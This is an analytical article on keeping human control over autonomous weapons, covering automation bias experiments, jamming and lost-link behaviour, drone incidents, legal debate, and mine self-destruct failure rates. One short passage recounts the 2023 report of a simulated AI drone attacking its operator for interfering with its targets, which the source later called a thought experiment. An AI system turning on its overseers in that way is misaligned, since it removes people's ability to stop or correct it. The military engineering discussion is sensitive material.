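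Showing supervisors how confident the machine is can help if that confidence changes with the evidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this on 30 instructor pilots, who used an imperfect aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its confidence rise and fall during the flight. Those who saw the changes stalled less often and were more willing to reverse a bad decision. The West Point cadets responded to a cruder signal, which was how much testing the adviser had supposedly had. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The adviser was wrong equally often in both cases, although it would be sensible in real life to give more weight to a well-tested one.

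A confidence figure is only as reliable as the data used to calculate it. If radar interference produces a steady track that looks exactly like a missile, the computer may display a high confidence figure, and an operator who relies on that figure will be more likely to fire.

Displays that point to the reason for a classification have a similar weakness. In a 2025 study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people who read X-rays saw the AI's verdict and a coloured map of the areas that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 for students). People need to stop a weapon when the machine is wrong, and in those cases the display made readers less accurate. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a stop function, even though this display would improve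 it as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. The study does not separate the effect of the map from that of the verdict, so a map without a verdict might do better.

Less is known about displays of system status, although soldiers want them. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) reports on questionnaires and trials by a US Army laboratory, including a survey of 88 soldiers about lethal autonomous weapons. The soldiers most often asked for weapons that were reliable, simple to use and did not slow the unit down. They also asked for kill switches, emergency stops, self-destruct devices and a display of what the system was doing. They doubted that voice commands would work in the noise and confusion of battle. As of March 2025, the laboratory had not yet carried out its planned study of override functions.

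A status display, such as a line reading "Automatic: will fire when launcher is ready", could prevent errors like the tactical director's in 2003. It is cheap to test in a simulator and doesn't depend on the computer having classified the target correctly.

### Training with faults

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes has little effect while they are using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether patterns had more dark or light cells. Some had help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. People without the AI got 4% of those patterns wrong, people with it got 35% wrong, and people with both the AI and a warning about its errors got 32% wrong. The warning seems to have helped more afterwards. When everyone worked without the AI, the warned group got 15% of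 the same patterns wrong and the unwarned group 24%. People who had never used the AI got 6% wrong, so both groups had apparently learned its mistake.

Letting people experience an automated system's faults during training works better than only warning them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed breakdowns. Some of them saw the computer make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the wrong diagnoses later checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. The training did not eliminate the risk, because people who check more can still accept a wrong answer.

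In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) distinguish routine expertise, the ability to do the job when everything works, from adaptive expertise, the ability to cope when it does not. Crews need the first before they can learn the second. Automation tends to make training harder rather than shorter, because operators have to learn both the job and how the machine can get it wrong. According to the report, obstacles to adaptive expertise include problems with Patriot training, job changes and trainees' motivation to become real specialists.

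*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, who were asked to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. They ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and automation bias second from last, although the warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others did.

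This ranking is weak evidence that automation bias is rare, because people who accept a machine's output without checking it are unlikely to know how often it has misled them. But the two problems are connected, because a crew can't question a label sensibly without knowing which measurements produced it and when those measurements tend to fail. The Tornado's missing identification reply is an example of such a failure.

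Instructors can also overdo fault training. A crew that sees a false missile in every other exercise may hesitate over a real one. The best exercises would probably mix long stretches of correct tracks with an occasional unannounced fault, but they take far more simulator time than drills in which something happens every few minutes.

### Students, simulators and frequent faults

These experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting what a real crew would do. Many of the participants were students or members of the public, and the more realistic studies were often very small. Researchers are making the equipment more lifelike, and *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. But participants are still in no danger. They are penalized a few points for wrongly holding fire, whereas Captain Rogers believed he might lose his ship.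 Such fear probably makes people more willing to fire, so laboratory results may overstate how often a frightened crew would stop an engagement.

Faults are also far too common in the laboratory to represent a fielded system, which might mislabel one friendly flight in 10,000. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, and the radiologists' system was wrong in 12 of its last 40 suggestions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, a real crew would be less likely to catch a given fault than participants who see one every few minutes. More reliable software would then cause fewer errors overall, but people would be worse at catching those that remained.

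Participants in the aircraft experiments also saw a picture, received advice and were then prompted on screen to make a decision. The experiments could measure whether people followed bad advice, but not whether they failed to act because the system had given no warning. On the Gettysburg, nobody on watch knew that the identification system had failed, and they received no on-screen prompt to judge whether it was working.

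## Weapons that lose contact with their operators

Commands to a drone over a battlefield travel by radio, which an enemy has good reason to block, so the person supervising it cannot count on them arriving as the participants in those experiments usually could. If the link is blocked, the weapon follows the lost-link behaviour that somebody chose before launch.

### Jamming and the stop command

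A jammer blocks a command by transmitting noise on the same frequency. It succeeds if the noise is strong enough, compared with the command, when both reach the weapon's receiver. In open air and with similar antennas,

noise / command = (P(jammer) / P(operator)) × (d(operator) / d(jammer))²

where P is transmitting power and d is distance from the weapon. Suppose the operator is 20 km from the target, a jammer of equal power stands beside the target, and the weapon flies straight from one to the other. Halfway there, the noise and the command are equally strong. One kilometre from the target, the noise is 361 times stronger. The link is therefore most likely to fail during the attack itself, when the operator has the best view of the target and may have the most reason to call the weapon off. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies help, sometimes a great deal, but the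 jammer keeps the advantage of being closer.

Encryption keeps an enemy from disarming the weapon with a false stop command, but it cannot get a genuine command through radio interference.

A link also has two directions, and either can fail alone. If the return link from the aircraft fails, the operator may still be able to send an order but can no longer see what the aircraft is doing.

Some drones receive commands through an optical fibre that unspools behind them instead of by radio. Russia has turned to both fibre-optic and autonomous drones to get round Ukrainian jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Jamming doesn't work on either kind, but an operator can break off an attack only with the fibre-optic kind. The fibre limits the drone's range, and it can snag or snap, so these drones still need a programmed response to losing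 contact.

### Choosing the lost-link behaviour

| Behaviour | Reason to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can correct a mistake or respond to a change |
| Loiter | The link may come back | The fuel runs out and the weapon comes down wherever it is |
| Return | The force keeps the weapon | A live warhead flies back over friendly troops, perhaps with faulty navigation |
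| Land, or stop in the water | The movement ends quickly | The enemy captures the weapon, or it lies in somebody's way |
| Self-destruct | Little remains to capture or step on | The blast or debris hits people below, or the device fails or goes off by accident |

Self-destruct mechanisms can be triggered by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot cites a Pentagon test report describing how an operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and activated the self-destruct mechanism of a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter.

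If a weapon that loses contact does anything other than continue its attack, an enemy can defeat the attack by jamming the weapon's communications. Commanders therefore have a strong military reason to choose continuing, the one behaviour that leaves nobody able to intervene, and this reason gets stronger as jamming improves.

A weapon can be designed to attack unless it receives an order to stop, which resembles a veto, or to attack only while it keeps receiving permission, which resembles approval. If the link is lost, the operator can no longer stop the first kind, while the second stops automatically. Designers can also vary the behaviour during a mission, so that a drone returns if it loses contact before arming but destroys itself over open ground if it loses contact afterwards.

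Designers have to decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. A drone flying at 50 m/s covers 500 metres during a ten-second wait and 3 km during a one-minute wait. With a very short wait, though, the drone would give up its mission whenever a hill briefly blocked the signal.

### The Reaper over Afghanistan

Early on 13 September 2009, American operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course out of the country, so a crewed Air Force aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down. It hit a mountainside in a remote part of northern Afghanistan, and there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

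Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds details from Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks disclosed. The operators in the United States tried repeatedly to regain control. As a last resort, an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield shot the Reaper down with a missile before it could enter Tajikistan.

The Air Force did not explain in its announcement how the Reaper was programmed to behave or why it kept heading for the border. A spokesman quoted by Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, declined to speculate about the cause. The case is therefore good evidence that operators could not stop the drone remotely, but weaker evidence about which part of the system failed.

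Shooting down the Reaper worked because a fighter was within reach, the drone flew slowly enough to be caught before the border, and the ground below was nearly empty. Those conditions would rarely all hold for a missile in its last minute of flight or a small drone over a town.

Two smaller American drones had disappeared earlier that year while supporting the war in Afghanistan. On 20 April a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost its return link and did not fly back to its base, according to the U.S. Air Force (2009). Searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position. A second Predator lost its return link on 13 May, and nobody found it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Damage or a loss of power can take away an aircraft's link and its ability to fly home at the same moment, in which case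 no lost-link behaviour would help, so these losses were not necessarily failures of the return programme.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

The return programme failed on 2 August 2010, when the Navy was testing a Fire Scout helicopter for surveillance work in southern Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should then have returned to base by itself, but it flew 23 miles north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. According to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), it was out of control for about 20 minutes, and the aviation authorities and NORAD, the North American air defence command, received alerts.

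According to FlightGlobal, the Navy attributed the incident to a "software anomaly" that allowed the Fire Scout helicopter to deviate from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that an unfortunate action by a user contributed. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights while it dealt with the fault.

This is also one of the few recorded cases in which people regained control in time. The operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and turned the helicopter round about 40 miles from the capital, or some 35 minutes away at its average speed until then. The second station would have been much less useful in a war, because a jammer that blocks one station's signal can often block the other's too.

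Before the fault in its return programme appeared, the Navy could have described the Fire Scout as an aircraft that returns safely if it loses contact, and that description would have satisfied any written rule requiring a planned response to lost contact. A return programme may run only after something else has gone wrong, so an error in it can go unnoticed through many normal flights.

### Boats that stopped in the way

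An uncrewed boat that stops on the water can cause a collision. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another uncrewed boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the collision from videos. Two rival American manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats.

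A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing an uncrewed BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so neither accident has an official account. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside software that controlled them. The video shows what happened in the collision, but the explanation depends on that one source.

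The accidents suggest two requirements. First, when a boat in a group stops, the others need either a working link between them or sensors that recognise obstacles, so that they can steer round it. Second, before anyone attaches a tow line, the boat needs a physical cut-off that prevents its engine from restarting, whatever the software does.

Somebody also has to recover a boat that has stopped. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on another Navy exercise, after which crews towed drone boats to shore through the night until nine in the morning. Four sailors wrote that the software needed immediate correction because of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Towing boats all night would be far more dangerous within range of an enemy.

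### Faults rather than disobedience

The published explanations for these incidents involve broken links, faulty software and poor procedure. No public inquiry into them has found a machine that received a valid stop command and resisted it.

The best-known story of an AI drone attacking its operator described a "thought experiment", as its US Air Force source later explained. News outlets had reported in 2023 that the drone did this in a simulation because the operator interfered with its targets (Bode and Watts, *Loitering munitions*, 2023, introduction).

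This is mildly reassuring about weapons that can receive commands, but it is no evidence either way about weapons without a link, because they receive no commands to resist.

### Calling off a loitering munition

Manufacturers of loitering munitions often advertise a "wave-off" function, which lets an operator abort a strike if circumstances change. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined public information on 24 models that at least 16 countries had acquired. Manufacturers say that most existing models have this function and require an operator to authorise each strike.

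An operator can call off a munition's attack mid-dive only if the link between them works in both directions. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* describes this ability in the Switchblade, an American munition small enough for a soldier to carry. The Switchblade sends video to the operator, who approves a target, and it then begins its dive. If the operator sees a civilian walk into the picture, they can command the munition to pull up, after which it can circle again or fly elsewhere.

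The time available to abort a dive is short but often usable. In an invented example, a munition starts its dive 600 metres from the target at 40 m/s, so the dive lasts 15 seconds. If the video and the command together take one second to travel, and the munition cannot pull out in the last two seconds, the operator has 12 seconds to notice a civilian and react. The link may not last the whole dive, however, because trees, buildings and hills increasingly block the signal as the munition nears the ground.

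Combat has revealed more about the link between operator and weapon than about the wave-off. The United States sent Ukraine 700 Switchblades after the Russian invasion of 2022, but Ukrainian troops used them less as Russian air defence and electronic warfare improved, according to The National Interest's *Switchblade*. A weapon that needs an operator's approval should fail safely, without attacking, if jamming breaks the link before the operator has approved a target. But if jamming keeps stopping an army's weapons from attacking, the army will look for weapons that don't need the link.

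Nobody has published figures on how often operators have called off a dive, or how often they tried and failed. Bode and Watts found that gaps in the public data fundamentally limited what anyone could learn about the quality of human control. Outsiders will probably learn that a dive was called off only if the operator's side releases the video.

Many newer drones still need an operator's approval to attack, but the operator may be unable to call the attack off. The operator picks a target, software locks on to it, and the drone can finish the attack even if the enemy then jams it. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports a tenfold increase in successful strikes with AI guidance since the start of 2026 and says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". That decision starts the attack, but if the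 link fails for the last 500 metres and the drone flies at 30 m/s, nobody can change it for about 17 seconds before impact.

### The test near Bakhmut

A smaller number of drones also choose the target without a link to an operator. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. He said ten quadcopters flew to an area at the front, then searched for targets and attacked them in what he called "Terminator mode".

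Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even a video feed. If that is accurate, nobody could have aborted an attack by radio once the autonomous mode was on. It is less clear whether anyone could have recalled the drones en route. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes them as cutting their communications link, which suggests they had one at first. The public accounts do not mention a timer or any other automatic stop.

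The Ukrainians also inferred the deaths. They concluded from later flights by piloted drones that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Such flights can show bodies but may not show which weapon killed them, particularly at a front where both sides are firing. It is also unclear what the rest of the ten drones hit.

All of this comes from one person, Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in selling drones. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that he claims first-hand knowledge of the test, although it did not involve his present company. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The story is plausible, since the technology existed by 2024 and it would be odd to invent a test that Ukraine's own rules forbid. But it establishes much less about how the drones behaved than headlines about the first autonomous killings implied.

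### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, was flying towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

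By their account, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software was meant to pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Some parts of their case are stronger than others.

It is fairly well established that no operator could reach these drones by radio. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, says that the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator and that no radio signals came from the group of about six that included the fatal one. The lack of signals alone would be weak evidence, because a drone can receive a stop command without transmitting anything, but it cannot do so without an antenna.

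The claim that the drones could choose targets is more of an inference. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two of the recovered drones contained its Jetson Orin minicomputer. This computer can recognise targets, but it can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, and the investigators found such pictures on it. The claim about targets therefore depends on the code, which Ukrainian officials say they could read because the module was not encrypted. The two drones that reporters photographed had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

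Other finds make the account more credible. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which also lacked the parts needed for operator control. That analysis also came from Ukrainian technicians, so it is not fully independent.

Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely right, the software may not have chosen the people the drone killed. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so the immediate cause was probably poor navigation. A pilot watching through the camera might have steered around the building or hit it too.

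A working abort function would also have needed someone willing to use it. The people who launched the drone had chosen a petrol station in a city as its target, and there is no sign that they would have called it back. A stop function can protect civilians only from harm that the attacker does not intend.

Nothing in the reports indicates a timer or a boundary that would have ended the flight. Several drones from these attacks failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so any self-destruct devices they carried did not work. The defenders could still stop a Molniya, but only by shooting it. Three days after the strike, Euromaidan Press reported the first confirmed interception of the autonomous version.

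Ukraine is developing similar weapons. According to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests have been reported.

### Whether a weapon without a link may choose targets

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that existing law cannot deal with attacks by weapons that have lost contact with their operators. Once an enemy jams a drone, people's liability depends only on what they did before launch. They may have approved a category of target without seeing the object the drone hits. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict a commander for a death that nobody foresaw or watched. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a binding treaty that would place duties on states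 and make companies liable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects on more practical grounds that nobody can correct the software in jammed areas, though it accepts that these areas provide the strongest military case for autonomy. It proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Nobody would be watching a weapon without a link during those seconds, so for that weapon the rule would work only as a ban that a commander could waive.

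Others hold that people can exercise enough control beforehand. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that it is permissible for armed forces to use weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time. Kramer reports that some experts go further and say future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary bomb or shell has no means of checking what it is about to hit.

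The comparison with shells is fair up to a point. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. But a gunner chooses where the shell lands, and it usually arrives within a minute or two. A searching drone may attack something that was not there when its operator launched it. How much this matters depends on how long the drone searches and what might enter the area, which a simple formula can express:

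expected wrong choices = λ × T × q × (1 − s)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Civilian vehicles entering the search area per hour |
| T | Length of the search, in hours |
| q | Chance that the drone takes a civilian vehicle for a target |
| s | Chance that an operator stops the attack, which is zero without a link |

In the following cases q is 0.5, and all the values are invented.

| Place | Vehicles per hour | Search | Chance of a stop | Expected wrong choices |
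|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm track | 2 | 10 minutes | None | 0.17 |
| Farm track | 2 | 10 minutes | 75% | 0.04 |
| Farm track | 2 | 2 minutes | None | 0.03 |
| City road | 200 | 2 minutes | None | 3.3 |

On the farm track, cutting the search from ten minutes to two protects civilians slightly better than a fairly good wave-off does. This supports the case for limits, although a two-minute search will also find fewer real targets. On the city road, the same limit is nearly useless because the drone would almost certainly use its one warhead on a civilian vehicle unless it found a real target first.

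Limits on target type reduce q, but they work badly when the targets are people. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at that moment, and neither a map nor a timer can detect the change. Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut drones this way: "Everything it sees will be killed". That would include soldiers trying to surrender, even in a field without a single civilian. This seems to be the strongest argument against letting a weapon without a link to its operator choose human targets. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that attacks only radars or warships far from civilians.

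Bode and Watts want states both to keep direct human control over each targeting decision and to limit how long and over what area these weapons operate. They would also keep weapons that choose their own targets out of populated areas and ban them from targeting people.

Anyone who relies on preset limits also has to show that the weapon stayed within them. According to Small Wars Journal, an attack without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and the explosion usually destroys whatever the drone recorded. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some of the drones failed to explode.

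## Self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms

A weapon without a radio link can still carry a device that automatically makes it harmless. Governments first required such devices more than a century ago for naval mines and torpedoes, which also could not be recalled.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. A mine drifting at an assumed 1 m/s travels 3.6 km in that hour. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

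It is hard to tell what these rules achieved. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that sense a passing ship. It has still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. Much more evidence exists about land mines and cluster munitions, for which later rules and policies set failure rates.

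### How a mine ends its own life

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), an agreement on land mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, defines three mechanisms. A self-destruct mechanism blows the mine up. A self-neutralising mechanism disables the mine without destroying it, for example by blocking the fuze. A self-deactivating mine stops working when a part it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

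Self-destruction and self-neutralisation both need a mechanism to work at the right moment, so a fault can leave the mine live. Self-deactivation only needs the battery to run down, which makes it a good backup if the mine cannot fire without power. But the battery drains slowly, and a person who finds the mine cannot see whether it is flat.

American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the ground, have a self-destruct timer and a battery that runs down. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress on mines in the 1991 Gulf War, quotes the Army's description of how they work. Each mine needs two signals to arm, one usually physical, such as spin, and one electronic, which also starts the timer. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, it tests its circuits, and about one in 200 fails the test and explodes at once. The rest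 are set to stay active for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. They begin to self-destruct after 80% of that time, which is 3 hours and 12 minutes for the four-hour setting. Starting early gives friendly troops a margin of safety but weakens the minefield before the set time is up.

### The limits in Amended Protocol II

For remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, the protocol's technical annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas. The self-destruct clause in the 2025 rolling text on autonomous weapons has no figures.

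Suppose the self-destruct mechanism only just complies and fails in 10% of mines. Then

0.10 × P(deactivation fails, if self-destruction failed) ≤ 0.001

Self-deactivation has to work in at least 99% of the mines that failed to self-destruct. If the two mechanisms fail independently, an engineer can check this on any sample of mines. If one fault can disable both, a 99% success rate across all mines is not enough. In the worst case, every mine that fails to deactivate has also failed to self-destruct, so 1% of all mines stay live, which is ten times the 0.1% limit.

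A shared part can also make a mine safer. If the timer and the fuze use the same battery, a dead battery that prevents self-destruction also prevents the mine from working.

The self-deactivation backup matters more than one might expect from the 30-day limit. In the table, a mine with neither mechanism is assumed to stay live for 30 years, and the mechanisms in the other mines are assumed to fail as often as the annex allows.

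| Mechanisms | Average time a mine stays live |
|---|---|
| None | 30 years |
| Self-destruction only | About 3 years |
| Self-destruction and self-deactivation | About 50 days |

With self-destruction alone, nearly all of the average comes from the one mine in ten that fails.

The limits apply only to activated mines, so a mine that never armed does not count as a failure even if it could explode when someone handles it. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no rates. States could also defer meeting the limits for up to nine years for mines they had already made. The United Nations' treaty status page, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 107 parties.

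### American mines in Kuwait

American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs. The Department of Defense told GAO that 99.99% of such mines self-destruct and that more than 99.999% self-deactivate. It based these rates on proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines, none of which remained live afterward. But the Army's own field manual stated that 2% to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended.

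After the war an American contractor, Conventional Munitions Systems, cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield and reported finding 1,977 unexploded American mines. At the department's failure rate, all the mines used in the war would have left about 12 unexploded.

The department objected that the contractor had misidentified some of the ordnance. The objection had some merit, because the contractor reported 746 mines of an artillery-fired anti-tank type and American forces had fired only 432. But excluding that type still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times as many as expected. The department gave GAO no alternative count, and its own project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and judged the records thorough and accurate.

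Those 1,231 are about 1% of the mines used, not counting the disputed type. If the contractor identified them correctly, the true share of duds was probably higher, because the count leaves out six sectors of Kuwait and all of Iraq.

A dud may be a mine that never armed rather than one whose timer failed. In tests of the Gator, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing never armed. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators dropped in the war would have survived landing but never armed, easily enough to explain the 1,046 that the contractor found. The official figure could therefore be roughly right for mines that armed but still be a poor guide to what people would find afterwards. The result was similar in a later test of Volcano, another American system, in which 66 of 564 mines failed in some way but GAO lists only one of them as a dud that was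 armed and able to explode.

The Kuwaiti count is weaker evidence about the batteries, which should have run down long before the clearance teams arrived. Some of the contractor's staff believed they had seen Gators explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, and suspected that the desert heat was the cause. If they were right, flat batteries had kept the mines from working as designed but had not made the explosive safe.

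### A bomblet with a second chance

Nobody knows how many Gators fell in the contractor's sector, so their true failure rate can't be calculated. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) comes closer to a true rate for an Israeli bomblet used in southern Lebanon in 2006. Each artillery shell releases 49 of these bomblets, so the researchers could use the shell parts on the ground to estimate how many had landed.

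The M85 bomblet is designed to explode on impact. If it does not, a burning delay should set it off a few seconds later. Manufacturers and armies put its failure rate below 1%, and Norwegian tests in 2006 came close, with 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, or 1.1%. At the three Lebanese sites with good enough data, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

These samples are small, with 42 duds among at most 392 bomblets. They are also biased, because clearance teams hear only about places where something failed to explode, but this bias cannot explain the gap. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds and might go unreported. The rest would have an average failure rate of about 2.6%, still far below 10%.

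The Norwegian results also reveal why the self-destruct device helped so little.

| What happened in the Norwegian tests | Bomblets |
|---|---|
| Exploded without needing the self-destruct device | 9,278 |
| Failed on impact, then self-destructed | 26 |
| Failed on impact and failed to self-destruct | 9 |
| Did not arm fully, so could do neither | 95 |

The device worked in 26 of the 35 bomblets that needed it, or 74%, but cut the total number of duds by only a fifth, from 130 to 104. Even a perfect device would have left 95 duds, just over 1%, because it cannot start until the bomblet has armed. It also uses the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator makes both fail. A backup with its own arming mechanism and detonator would avoid these shared failures but would be hard to fit into a bomblet that weighs about 300 grams.

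### Why more failed in the field

Test ranges tend to have ground where impact fuzes work best. The Norwegian range is flat, hard gravel, so very few bomblets needed the self-destruct device. More would need it on soft or overgrown ground. In Lebanon, about half the duds from normally opened shells were fully armed, which means both fuzes had failed in roughly 5% of the bomblets there, compared with 0.1% in Norway.

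Terrain causes similar problems for mines. According to GAO, 5% to 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges, and artillery-delivered mines do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of impact. During the Gulf War, blowing sand buried mines lying on the surface.

Firing conditions also affect the failure rate. A stronger propellant charge makes a shell spin faster, which can jam or break the bomblets' fuzes as they leave the shell. In tests in Norway, the failure rate rose to 1.47% with the strongest charge, and some countries' guns can use a stronger one. Gun crews can also set a shell's fuze wrongly, so that the shell opens too low or not at all. King and colleagues excluded such shells from their failure rates. Including them would raise the rate at one Lebanese site from 12.2% to 25%.

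Each of these causes is convincing, but together they may not account for a tenfold difference, and some of the gap remains unexplained. King and colleagues describe conditions in Lebanon as favourable, with mostly hard ground, fairly new bomblets and gun crews who were not under fire.

Bomblets without a self-destruct device have generally had higher failure rates. American forces expected 2% to 4% of their bomblets to fail in the Gulf War, but a Defense Department document put the rate for one rocket-delivered type, the M77, at 10% to 20%. Human Rights Watch gives a range of 5% to 23% for the same type in tests, so in this case tests had already pointed to a higher rate than expected. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates a failure rate of at least 20% for two older artillery types, based on Norwegian People's Aid's experience of clearing them. The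 M85's rate is roughly half that, but King and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the self-destruct device, because the M85 was also newer and better made.

A failed safety device can make clearance harder. Clearance workers can sometimes make an older bomblet safe by pushing part of its fuze back into place, but the M85's mechanism locks once it has armed, which prevents this. Unarmed duds are also dangerous. Norwegian People's Aid describes a test in which researchers put unarmed duds into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, and about 24% exploded.

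Some governments wanted the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions to exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices, but it contains no such exemption. Norwegian People's Aid reports that the M85 study informed the negotiations. The organisation supports the ban and helped to produce the study, so it is not neutral, but its argument about the number of duds does not depend on the disputed failure rates. It calculates in its *Notice of Re-Release* that even a 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

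### The time before the timer runs out

During the ground offensive of 1991, some American units entered Gator minefields that nobody had told them about. An Army report blamed the Air Force for flying more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them. Another document described information about the mines' locations and timer settings as "next to impossible to obtain". Troops who did not know when the timers had started could not tell when the mines would self-destruct.

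Setting a shorter time would have reduced this danger, but an enemy can wait out a four-hour minefield. Officers who reviewed the war asked instead for mines that commanders could switch on and off, which would let them open a lane when plans changed.

Remote switching requires a working link and an operator, and armed forces do not always want to depend on either. In 2002 the Pentagon was developing a system to replace its older anti-personnel mines. In the new system, an operator would control each explosion. GAO reports that the programme, expected to cost more than $507 million, was on hold while officials decided whether to let commanders turn off operator control and leave unattended mines to explode on contact.

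Timers are less useful for drones than for mines. Most of a mine's danger to civilians comes after the fighting has moved on, and in the example above the two mechanisms cut the time a mine stays live from 30 years to 50 days. A loitering munition can make a wrong attack only while it is flying, and its fuel already limits that time, so a timer prevents wrong attacks only if it cuts the flight short.

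A self-destruct timer helps reduce the danger after a drone's flight, because a drone that runs out of fuel comes down with its warhead. If the fuze needs power, it should eventually stop working, much as a mine deactivates when its battery runs out, but someone still has to remove the explosive.

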